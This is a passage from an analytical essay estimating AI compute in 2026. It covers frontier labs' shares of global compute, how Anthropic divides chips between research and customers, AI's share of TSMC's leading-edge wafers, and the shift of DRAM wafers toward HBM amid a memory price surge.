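Anthropic's total is less certain. Fourfold growth would give it about 4 million H100e, and matching OpenAI's gigawatts might give it 6 million. Its spending is more consistent with the lower figure. Forlini reported that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, enough to rent about 2 GW at the same prices. The larger SpaceX deal should have added a lot since then. If Anthropic still pays about $3 per H100e-hour, $3.1 billion a month would rent 1.4 million H100e, more than You could confidently attribute to the whole company at the end of 2025.

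If the world's operating total grew 2.6-fold, from 16 million H100e to about 42 million at the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would then have roughly 26% to 31% of it, up from about 17% a year earlier. This rough calculation relies partly on forecasts, but it suggests their share is growing at least as fast as in You's illustration.

SpaceX is also expanding quickly. Musk planned to have more than 1 million GPUs running by the end of the year, most of them Nvidia Blackwells, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That would be more than 2 million H100e, though Anthropic may be renting over half of it. In November Musk said Anthropic could seek another 10 GW from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

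DeepMind's share of Google's compute has probably changed little, since Google expected just over half of its AI capacity to go to its cloud business in 2026. Meta's lab may have gained more from the company's shift in priorities. If the labs at Google and Meta together still use about 15% of the world's compute, the five largest labs now have close to half of it.

Anthropic has signed contracts for much more. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion by early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. This figure is a poor guide to its future share, because some of the contracts run for 20 years and much of the money will pay for chips that don't exist yet.

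Anthropic's ability to keep outbidding others depends largely on its revenue, which grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third, when it reached $17 billion. Over the same period, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the expensive short-term compute and to $2 billion in charges for matching donations.

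### Research, training and serving users

A lab can also train larger models without increasing its share of the world's AI compute, by using chips for training that it had used for research experiments or inference (running finished models for users).

The clearest recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before listing its shares. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Research and development, which includes experiments and the training of new models, already uses more than half of Anthropic's compute, so the company could not double that share even by shutting down its products completely.

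A single training run could grow by more, because a lab could also move chips to it from experiments. Suppose a lab uses 10% of its compute for its largest run, 55% for other research and 35% for users. If the run's share rose to 50%, the run could be five times larger. A lab whose total compute quadruples every year would get the same increase in about 14 months without changing the split. It would also keep its experiments, which researchers need to decide what to train and how.

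Taking chips from users is also costly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than five dollars for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. This ratio is somewhat overstated if cloud companies' own chips served some of those customers. Anthropic also told investors that customers consistently wanted more than its compute could provide. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reported that the company rushed to sign cloud deals in 2026 when demand for its coding and office products took it by surprise. Anthropic planned to use the first Colossus capacity to serve Claude users, co-founder Tom Brown said in a statement quoted by Techopedia.

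Early in the year, Patel expected serving users to take up most of Anthropic's new capacity. He assumed that Anthropic would add $6 billion of revenue each month for ten months, and that serving these customers would cost about $40 billion a year, or two thirds of the added revenue. That would take 4 GW, before any increase for research. The later filing implies that serving users costs at most 18% of revenue. At that rate, the same customers would need only about 1 GW, leaving far more of the new capacity for research and training.

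The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) expects more of Anthropic's compute to earn revenue as demand for training stabilizes. But that demand may not stabilize soon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Such a plan would require a lot of compute for research.

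Training compute can grow even as its share of the total shrinks, because revenue from serving users helps pay for more chips. Anthropic's compute cost 160% of its revenue in 2025, and investors covered the difference. In the first half of 2026, it cost 55% of revenue. If a lab's total compute quadruples while the share for research and training falls from two thirds to half, research and training compute still triples.

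## AI chips' share of the most advanced processor wafers

However the labs divide the world's AI chips among themselves, the number of new chips depends on how many wafers AI companies can get.

AI's share of advanced logic wafers in 2026 is probably about a third, based on putting two estimates on a common basis. Epoch AI found that four AI chip designers used about 12% of these wafers in 2025. SemiAnalysis forecast in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's output of N3, its 3 nm family of processes, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different years, processes and chips.

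### How Epoch AI counted the wafers

Epoch's study covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose how many wafers each customer gets, so Epoch works backward from its estimates of chip sales. For each type of chip, it calculates how many logic wafers, how much packaging and how much HBM the designer must have used. The formula for logic is:

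logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer has room for 30 two-die processors, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of the assembled packages work. Each wafer then yields about 20 finished processors, so a million processors need about 50,000 wafers.

The model counts each chip's wafer at a date before the chip's sale, because weeks pass between finishing a wafer and selling the chip. It then adds chips that designers had made but not sold, since these used wafers but don't appear in sales figures. For example, US export rules left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, that it could not sell.

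Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. It then allows for the roughly 10% of capacity that other companies own. The results are close to SemiAnalysis' counts of N3 wafers for 2025, at 4% to 13% higher depending on the quarter.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch's estimate is the median result, and its uncertainty range is the middle 90% of results.

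Epoch AI originally put the four designers' share of logic wafers at 12%, but its later methodology gives about 10%. The choice of comparison period can explain most of the difference. The four designers spent about $7 billion on logic wafers in 2025, enough to buy roughly 400,000. That is about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers made in the period Epoch originally used, twelve months starting about four months before the calendar year, and about 10% of the 3.8 million made in calendar 2025. The later methodology also lowers the designers' share of packaging from over 90% to about 87%.

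The later methodology gives a share of 7.1% for 2024, so the share rose about 1.4-fold in a year. This is close to the factor of 1.33 calculated earlier from growth in compute, wafer output and chip performance.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a softer constraint than memory or packaging, because AI chip designers could outbid other customers for wafers. Nvidia can certainly afford higher wafer prices. At about 35 H100s per wafer, a $17,500 wafer adds about $500 to the cost of each chip, which sold for at least $25,000. Doubling the wafer price would add another $500, or at most 2% of the selling price.

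Epoch AI's figure for logic is best treated as a minimum for AI's share, because *AI Chip Components* leaves out some designers of AI chips, including Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. It also excludes other chips that AI servers need, namely the host processors (general-purpose CPUs) that manage the AI chips and the network chips that connect them.

### Why the N3 forecast is so much higher

Until 2026, TSMC's N3 process was used mainly for phone and PC chips, while most AI chips used the older 5 nm family. That family includes the processes used for the H100 and the newer Blackwell generation (B200 and B300), although TSMC gives those processes names that begin with 4.

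In 2026 the main AI chip families are converging on N3. Nvidia is moving to it with Rubin and Amazon with Trainium3, while Google and AMD had already started using it with the TPU v7 and the MI350. Many other chips in AI servers are moving too, including Nvidia's Vera host processor, the switches that link its GPUs, and signal-processing chips for optical cables. SemiAnalysis counts host processors and network chips as AI demand, but Epoch counts only the AI chips themselves (accelerators).

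These other chips seem to use a lot of silicon. SemiAnalysis calculates that about 109,000 N3 wafers would let Nvidia make 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, or about 6 per wafer. Like the B300, Rubin has two large processor dies. If a wafer provides 35 working dies, as it did for the H100, it should be enough for about 17 GPUs. So the GPUs may use less than half of the N3 silicon in a Rubin system, although lower yields could explain part of the gap. The same wafers would make about 1.5 million TPU v7s, or 14 per wafer, which suggests the TPU calculation includes fewer supporting chips.

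N3 is also only part of the leading edge. In the third quarter of 2026, N3 provided 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, the 5 nm family 28%, and the new 2 nm family, N2, 8%, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026).

Because customers move chips between processes, AI's growing share of N3 wafers overstates its overall gains. When a phone maker moves a chip from N3 to N2, AI companies can take its N3 wafers, but the phone maker gets N2 wafers instead. In the N3 figures, this looks as if AI companies simply took wafers from the phone maker, even though TSMC made the shift possible by building N2 capacity. Similarly, when Nvidia replaces a Blackwell order with a Rubin order, AI's share of N3 rises and its share of 5 nm falls.

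### An estimate for 2026

A fairer measure is the share of all wafers at 5 nm and below that goes into AI systems. No single source gives this share for 2026, but a rough estimate is possible.

TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). That is about 2 million a year. If SemiAnalysis' forecast is right, AI systems use about 1.2 million of those wafers.

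We can reasonably estimate the number of 5 nm-family wafers TSMC sells from its revenue. Wafers brought in about 85% of its total revenue in late 2025. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, when total revenue was $46.7 billion, TSMC earned about $11 billion from 5 nm wafers that quarter. At 2025 prices, that rate amounts to 2.5 million wafers a year, or perhaps 2.4 million if prices have risen a little.

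AI's use of 5 nm wafers is the least certain part of the estimate. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, so demand for 5 nm should still be substantial. The estimate assumes 400,000 wafers for accelerators, the same number the four designers used across all processes in 2025, and another 200,000 for host processors and network chips.

N2 adds about 300,000 wafers, assuming a price of $30,000 per wafer and sales mostly in the second half of the year. Very few of these wafers went to AI. The estimate also assumes that TSMC still produces 90% of world output and that AI uses almost none of the rest.

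| Process | Wafers made in 2026 (millions) | Used in AI systems (millions) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 60% |
| TSMC 5 nm family | 2.4 | 0.6 | 25% |
| TSMC N2 | 0.3 | Almost none | Near 0% |
| Other manufacturers | 0.5 | Almost none | Near 0% |
| Total | 5.2 | 1.8 | 35% |

AI's overall share is not very sensitive to any one assumption. It would be 31% if AI used 0.4 million 5 nm wafers instead of 0.6 million, and 40% if it used 0.9 million. If AI's share of N3 wafers were 50%, its overall share would be 31%, and if it were 70%, the overall share would be 38%.

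This estimate includes host processors and network chips, which Epoch's 10% for 2025 does not. If accelerators use about half of AI's N3 wafers, they need 1 million wafers across both processes, or 19% of the total. Growth in compute suggests a lower figure. Accelerator wafers have recently increased about 1.85-fold a year, which would mean 740,000 in 2026, or 14%. Timing may explain some of the difference, since many wafers made in late 2026 will become chips in 2027. Accelerators alone therefore probably take 14% to 19% of the wafers in 2026, up from 10% in 2025.

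These figures leave AI much more room to grow than the N3 forecast does. If AI reached 86% of N3 in 2027, its share of that process could then grow by only another 16%. But if AI could eventually take 86% of all leading-edge wafers, its share could still grow about 2.5-fold from 2026.

### How wafers change hands

TSMC has to decide who gets its wafers, rather than simply selling them to the highest bidder, because its prices are far below what AI companies could pay. TechNode reported in June 2026 that N3 wafer prices might rise 15% in the second half of the year. With 17 two-die GPUs per wafer, an increase from $20,000 to $23,000 would add less than $200 to the cost of each GPU, which would hardly discourage an AI company.

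Ordering early helps customers secure wafers. According to Patel, Nvidia secured most of its N3 supply by placing large, non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. Customers sometimes also pay deposits. TSMC checks with memory and circuit board makers whether a customer will have enough other parts to use the wafers. Delays to some of Google's and Amazon's own chips made Nvidia's orders look safer to TSMC.

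Google asked TSMC for more TPUs too late to get many of them in 2026. Patel's firm saw several increases in planned TPU production over six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely because Google had agreed to sell chips to Anthropic. When Google's leaders later realized that they needed more TPUs themselves, TSMC told them it was sold out and could provide perhaps 5% to 10% more in 2026. Patel pieced this account together from supply chain data, so the companies' motives are partly his guess. The account would explain why Google also buys many Nvidia GPUs, even though its own chips suit it better.

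TSMC also prefers steady customers, because a sudden fall in orders could leave expensive factories idle. Amazon makes both a general-purpose CPU, Graviton, and an AI chip, Trainium, on N3. Patel said TSMC was more eager to provide wafers for Graviton than for Trainium, because it expects CPU demand to grow more slowly but more reliably.

TSMC's preference for steadier products has not protected phone makers. SemiAnalysis found that TSMC was clearly favoring AI infrastructure over consumer electronics in 2026. TSMC earns more from each AI chip because AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging. They have also driven most of its recent growth, while the phone market has barely grown. TSMC seems to put data center chips ahead of phone chips, and then to favor the steadier products among them. Some CPU makers may therefore keep wafers that they would lose if TSMC auctioned them.

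Design work adds another delay. An AI company can't use an N2 wafer that a phone maker gives up unless it already has a chip designed for N2, and preparing one takes more than a year. N3 wafers are easier to transfer in 2026 because several AI chips are ready for that process. Likewise, a phone maker that can't get enough N3 wafers for an existing processor has to wait for a new design before it can move to N2.

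*Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reported in July that makers of phone processors were moving their best models to N2, partly for better performance but mainly to avoid the heavily booked N3 lines. By September N2 was also short. *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, 2026) reported that these companies might have to keep their products divided between processes through 2027. The N2 shortage therefore limits how quickly phone processors can move off N3.

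The shortages have continued. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon had obtained more N3 wafers after finishing more AI chip designs. In October TSMC announced another N3 factory in Taiwan because of strong demand, but production there will only start in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

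None of these reports gives AI's actual share of N3 in 2026. They support SemiAnalysis' account of a severe shortage, but not necessarily its figure of just under 60%.

### Apple's changing position at TSMC

Of TSMC's customers, Apple has the most to lose. Its spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Over that period, Apple usually bought more than half of the first wafers on each new process. This gave TSMC the revenue and experience to fix early production problems. TSMC also knew Apple's orders up to three years ahead, which made building new factories less risky.

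Nvidia can now fund new factories as well. Apple's share of TSMC's revenue fell from a peak of 25% to 20% in 2025. Phone chips fell from 46% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 to 29% in 2025, while high-performance computing rose from 36% to 58%. High-performance computing also includes PC and server processors, so AI accounts for only part of the increase.

Patel expected Apple to take most of the N2 wafers made in 2026, about half in 2027, and a much smaller share after that. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple's share would fall to 48%, including wafers for a variant called A16. TSMC designed A16 mainly for data center chips, with power connections on the back of the wafer, and phone makers are expected to skip it.

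Apple may regain share on the following process, A14, which TSMC is designing for both phones and data centers. In a January report, Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple would take 67% of it, in which case AI would not keep gaining share with every new process. But Patel, who co-wrote the report, said two months later that Apple would no longer take the majority of new processes.

SemiAnalysis' view of N3 also seems to have changed in those two months. In January, its model showed Nvidia passing Apple on N3 only in the last quarter of 2027. In March, it showed AI taking 86% of N3 over all of 2027, leaving 14% for Apple and all other non-AI users. With that split, Apple could hardly stay ahead of Nvidia for most of the year. Such a large revision is a reason to be cautious about any forecast of wafer shares more than a year ahead.

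Patel doubts that TSMC would force Apple out of N2 to make room for AI. More likely, TSMC would give Apple slightly less than it ordered and ask it to reserve and pay for capacity earlier. Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needed and reduced the order during the year, but it may lose this flexibility.

Apple could also move some production away from TSMC. Kundojjala and colleagues consider Intel's 18A-P process a possible option for the basic versions of Apple's Mac processors. Moving a fifth of the wafers for these chips would bring Intel about $630 million, or 35,000 wafers at $18,000 each. If this freed the same number of N3 wafers at TSMC, AI companies could use them to build roughly 0.6 GW of Rubin systems.

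### How much AI could gain from phones

SemiAnalysis estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC gave a quarter of these (about 109,000) to AI, Nvidia could make roughly 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. Patel estimates that 1 GW of Rubin data center capacity needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, so this would be enough for about 2 GW.

The two figures are consistent. They imply about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the data center. That is twice the B300's maximum draw, about the usual ratio for a data center. This is only a rough check, because Rubin's power draw differs from the B300's.

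The same wafers could make about 1.5 million TPU v7s, equal to 3.5 million H100e. That is more than a quarter of the 13 million H100e the world added in 2025. But making these TPUs would increase AI's use of N3 wafers in 2026 by only about 9%.

SemiAnalysis' main forecast was for a smaller transfer. Phone makers had ordered wafers expecting shipments to grow slightly in 2026, but rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and SemiAnalysis expected consumer device shipments to fall by 10% to 15%. If N3 orders fell by the same percentage, AI could gain 44,000 to 66,000 wafers, enough for about 0.8 to 1.2 GW.

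Even all 437,000 wafers would support only about 8 GW, less than forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have between them by the end of 2026. Nvidia and Google would also need enough memory and packaging.

### Have phones and PCs run out of wafers to give?

In the March interview, Patel said the phone and PC industries had "no more capacity" to shift to AI. He pointed out that Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. From then on, he argued, AI could get more chips only if the chip industry made more.

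This claim is an exaggeration for logic wafers, and it conflicts with the forecast his own firm published the same month. AI's share of N3 can't rise from just under 60% to 86% unless other users' share falls. In the 2026 estimate, TSMC still makes about 2.9 million wafers at 5 nm and below for uses other than AI, of which about 0.8 million are N3, 0.3 million are N2 and 1.8 million are 5 nm.

Patel's claim is closer to the truth for N3 and N2. The remaining 0.8 million N3 wafers could in theory support about 15 GW of Rubin systems, but some are for server CPUs, which TSMC likes to supply and AI data centers also need. If SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2027 is right, AI will take most of the rest within a year. N2 will add little capacity for AI at first, because it is new, its capacity is already short, and few AI chips are designed for it.

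AI companies could take many more wafers from the 5 nm family, and they wouldn't have to wait for new designs. TSMC still makes Blackwell GPUs, so it could make more whenever other customers gave up 5 nm wafers. If GPUs use half of the advanced silicon in a Blackwell system, 100,000 wafers would make about 0.9 million B300s, or 2.2 million H100e. Taking a third of the 1.8 million wafers could therefore add about 13 million H100e, as much as the world added in 2025.

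AI companies have good reasons for not having done this already. Each B300 needs a lot of scarce memory, and a company with limited memory and electricity would rather use them for Rubin, which does far more computing per chip. Some 5 nm customers also have contracts or products that they can't easily move. AI companies may therefore be able to use only part of the 5 nm reserve.

TSMC can also increase N3 output by using older factories. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC was moving some manufacturing steps for N3 wafers to other plants, which frees N3 equipment to process more wafers. It expected TSMC to run N3 above 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

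### Could AI chips return to 7 nm?

Patel's interviewer suggested going back another generation, to 7 nm, the process Nvidia used for the A100 in 2020. He guessed that TSMC could make about 150,000 7 nm wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. His guess is consistent with TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026, when 7 nm provided 10% of wafer revenue.

The interviewer based his argument on arithmetic speed. At 16-bit precision, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second and a Blackwell chip a little over 1,000 trillion. Blackwell is about three times as fast, and part of that improvement came from better design rather than a better process. He suggested that if a modern 7 nm chip were only about half as good as a leading-edge one, the old factories might provide another 50 to 100 GW of AI chips.

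Patel gave several reasons why such chips would perform much worse than this comparison implies. One is that Nvidia designed the A100 mainly for 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 generation for 8-bit, and Rubin for 4-bit and 6-bit, so a comparison at 16 bits misses much of the improvement. However, a new 7 nm chip could also use numbers with fewer bits, so this objection applies more to the A100 than to a new design.

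His more important argument is about communication between chips. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so operators divide it among many. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, ran one of its models on groups of 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second inside a chip, about 1 terabyte per second between nearby chips, and about 0.1 between racks. A 7 nm chip has less computing power on each die, so a model has to be spread over more chips, and more of its data travels over the slow connections.

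Patel said that when the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 produce 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, Blackwell chips perform about 20 times as well as the H100 generation. The chips' arithmetic speeds differ by only a factor of two to three.

This example strongly supports his view that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to performance, but it is weaker evidence about 7 nm itself. Both generations use the 5 nm family, so the 20-fold gap must come mostly from networking, memory and system design. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to a 7 nm chip. The gap would probably be smaller for work that doesn't need such fast responses.

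Patel accepted that some improvements would carry over, but said others in Rubin would be impossible on 7 nm. Designers could also join more dies in one package, which reduces the need for slow connections. Huawei did this with its Ascend chips because it could not use newer processes. But Nvidia can do the same with 3 nm dies, so better packaging would not close the gap between the two processes.

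Chips made on older processes also use more electricity for the same work. The A100 does less than half as much arithmetic per kilowatt as the B200. A modern 7 nm design would do better than the A100, but it would still make poor use of a data center's fixed power supply.

Patel said AI companies might return to 7 nm, despite its higher costs and power use, if computing power became valuable enough. They would then have to design new chips for a process that leading AI chip designers left years ago, so the first would probably take more than a year to arrive.

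## Memory and packaging

Memory makes up around 90% of the silicon in an AI chip package with two GPU dies, according to a Micron engineer's talk covered in *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

AI already uses nearly all the world's HBM, but memory makers can produce more of it from wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM for phones, PCs and servers. AI's room to grow therefore depends on its share of all DRAM wafers.

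DRAMeXchange, the memory-price service of the research firm TrendForce, expects HBM to take about 22% of the DRAM wafers that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron start at the end of 2026, up from an estimated 18% a year earlier. It expects 30% at the end of 2027. A Samsung executive gave similar figures in September, about 20% at the time and nearly 30% in 2027, according to *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026).

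### How much HBM a DRAM wafer can make

Those wafers yield little memory. DRAMeXchange expects HBM to provide only 9% of the bits that DRAM makers supply in 2026. An HBM4 die has 256 banks (blocks of memory that can work at the same time), while a die of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, has 32. Running so many banks in parallel needs extra wiring and power delivery, as well as vertical connections through the stack, all of which take up space on the silicon.

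A good working figure is that HBM needs three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity. Micron puts the ratio at about three and says it grows with each generation. SemiAnalysis expected it to approach four with HBM4 in 2026. The DRAMeXchange shares imply a ratio of about 2.9 for 2026, because HBM makes up 9% of the bits but uses 22% of the wafers, with ordinary DRAM accounting for the rest of both.

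This three-to-one ratio greatly reduces how much memory AI can gain from consumer devices. In March, SemiAnalysis calculated that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free about 27,690 million gigabits of ordinary DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. But the same wafers would make only a third as many bits of HBM, about 9,230 million gigabits, or roughly a quarter of demand. The table shows the same conversion for SemiAnalysis' other cases.

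| Cut in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed (million gigabits) | Freed bits as a share of HBM demand | HBM gained at 3 to 1 | HBM gained at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 160% | 53% | 40% |

When HBM's share of wafers rises from 20% to 30%, ordinary DRAM loses 10 of its 80 wafers in every hundred, or 12.5% of its output. 卜 suggests that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM could be two to three times as large as the change in HBM's share, but this misapplies the threefold penalty. The penalty limits how much HBM those 10 wafers can make and doesn't increase the loss of ordinary DRAM.

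HBM4 also needs some advanced logic wafers, because each stack sits on a base die that controls it. In August these base dies took 50% to 60% of Samsung's 4 nm capacity for outside customers, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026). The 35% estimate of AI's share of leading-edge wafers in 2026 left out base dies, so it is slightly too low.

### AI's share of DRAM wafers

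AI servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM for their host processors. In Nvidia's racks, one host processor serves two GPUs. SemiAnalysis put the memory per host processor at 512 gigabytes in the Blackwell generation (256 per GPU) and 1,536 gigabytes in the Rubin generation (768 per GPU).

A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which needs as much wafer area as 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The host memory adds about 30% to the wafers that a B300's HBM uses. For Rubin, which has the same amount of HBM, host memory adds 67% to 89%, depending on whether HBM needs four or three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If AI servers in 2026 are mostly Blackwell with some Rubin, their ordinary DRAM takes perhaps 7% to 10% of all DRAM wafers. This is a rough estimate, since other companies' AI servers may have less host memory.

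According to SemiAnalysis' figures, halving phone and PC shipments would free 14% of DRAM demand, which implies that these devices use about 28% of it.

| Use in 2026 | Share of DRAM bits | Share of DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 9% | 22% |
| Ordinary DRAM in AI servers | 8–12% | 7–10% |
| Phones and PCs | 28% | 24% |
| Other servers and everything else | 51–55% | 44–47% |

AI's total share of DRAM capacity is around 30%. TrendForce (2025) reported an earlier estimate of about 20% for 2026, which is close to the share for HBM alone.

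Patel said consumer devices made up more than half of memory demand. This fits the table only if tablets, games consoles, televisions and other consumer products account for much of the last row.

If AI could eventually use 86% of DRAM wafers, the same ceiling as in the example for logic, its share could grow nearly threefold. But less than half of that increase could come from phones and PCs. Giving HBM every wafer now used for those devices would only slightly more than double HBM output. The rest would have to come largely from other servers, many of which AI companies also need. AI agents use general-purpose processors to schedule work and prepare data, and TrendForce (2026) found that new AI servers have about one host processor for every four GPUs or fewer, compared with one for every eight in the past.

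### The memory shortage of 2026

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58% to 63% in the second and 13% to 18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce forecast another 10% to 15% for the fourth, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Together these increases would roughly quadruple prices in a year. The increases slowed in the third quarter because makers of consumer electronics could not pass on more of the cost, even though supply had not improved.

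Higher memory prices quickly raised PC makers' costs. HP told investors in February that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, compared with 15–18% a quarter earlier. A 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5 that sold for $110 to $140 in August 2025 cost about $392 a year later. The research firm Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

Patel gave the example of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory. That memory cost Apple around $50 when DRAM was $3 to $4 a gigabyte, and it costs about $150 at $12 a gigabyte. Cheaper phones have less memory, but it makes up a larger part of their cost, and their makers have thinner margins to absorb the increase.

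In March Patel put phone sales at about 1.1 billion a year and said they might drop to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027.

Sales fell sharply, but not by that much. Manufacturers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter, 22% fewer than a year earlier and the steepest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Counterpoint's *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (Singh, 2026) put the fall at 20%. Four quarters this weak would still add up to just over 1 billion phones.

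Counterpoint's latest forecast is also milder than Patel's. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, it expects about 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026), which means falls of about 14% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. SemiAnalysis' March forecast of a 10% to 15% fall in consumer shipments was much closer than Patel's. Patel could still be partly right about 2027, since IDC thinks the market has not reached its lowest point and expects no recovery before 2028.

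He was right about which phones would disappear. Apple and Samsung gained share, while Chinese brands that depend on cheap phones lost the most. Cheap phones have less memory than average, so the slump freed less memory than the fall in shipments suggests. In SemiAnalysis' model, a 14% cut in all consumer devices would free about 4% of DRAM demand, enough for 15% of 2026 HBM demand at a three-to-one ratio. The true figure is probably lower.

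SemiAnalysis believed that Samsung had already planned for consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, and that its competitors had probably done the same, so this memory was not an unexpected surplus. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that by October makers were moving so much capacity to servers that phone companies still could not get enough memory, even though they were making fewer phones.

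AI companies pay these prices too. In March Patel estimated that memory took about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending. By August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and flash storage at 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expected total spending to rise by half in 2027, which implies that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 10%. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with the growth in AI chip orders, so either the 68% is too high or cloud companies will have to spend more than TrendForce expected.

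### Why expensive DRAM can hold back HBM

A memory maker that switches a wafer from ordinary DRAM to HBM gets a third as many bits from it. HBM therefore has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue, and more than that to cover the cost of stacking.

In 2026 it probably sold for far less. TrendForce put the average HBM price at $1.67 per gigabit, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). In May TrendForce forecast DRAM revenue of $618.7 billion for the year. SemiAnalysis' figures imply demand of roughly 396 billion gigabits, so the average price for all DRAM was about $1.56 per gigabit. By these figures, HBM cost only slightly more per bit than DRAM as a whole, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM brought in almost three times as much revenue as a wafer of HBM.

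This calculation combines figures from two firms and may exaggerate the gap. Tom's Hardware, for example, puts the price of HBM at about five times that of DDR5 per bit, though that ratio probably describes the market before the shortage. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) supports the direction of the gap, reporting TrendForce's finding that HBM had become less profitable than some server memory modules. HBM contracts fix prices for a year, so makers could not raise them when ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply.

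In July, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly using their spare and flexible capacity for server DDR5 and other ordinary memory, while still making the HBM they had promised to customers (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). Some of that DDR5 goes into AI servers, so AI's share of DRAM wafers can keep rising even when HBM's share rises more slowly.

AI chip companies can win wafers back for HBM by paying more, and they seem ready to do so. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 122% in 2027, to $3.70 per gigabit. At that price, a wafer of HBM would still bring in less than a wafer of ordinary DRAM at its average 2026 price, although the most expensive HBM4, at up to $5.50, would bring in more. Memory makers still plan to put nearly 30% of their wafers into HBM, so revenue per wafer is not their only concern. They may expect ordinary DRAM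 prices to fall eventually, or worry about losing their place as suppliers for future AI chips.

### Why AI chips can't switch to ordinary DRAM

The interviewer suggested to Patel that if ordinary DRAM gives three or four times as many bits per wafer, AI companies might be better off using it in their chips, at least for agents that work alone for hours and don't need to respond quickly.

The speed at which a chip can read its memory limits how fast it can run an AI model. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and a stored record of the text so far. If this data arrives slowly, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle.

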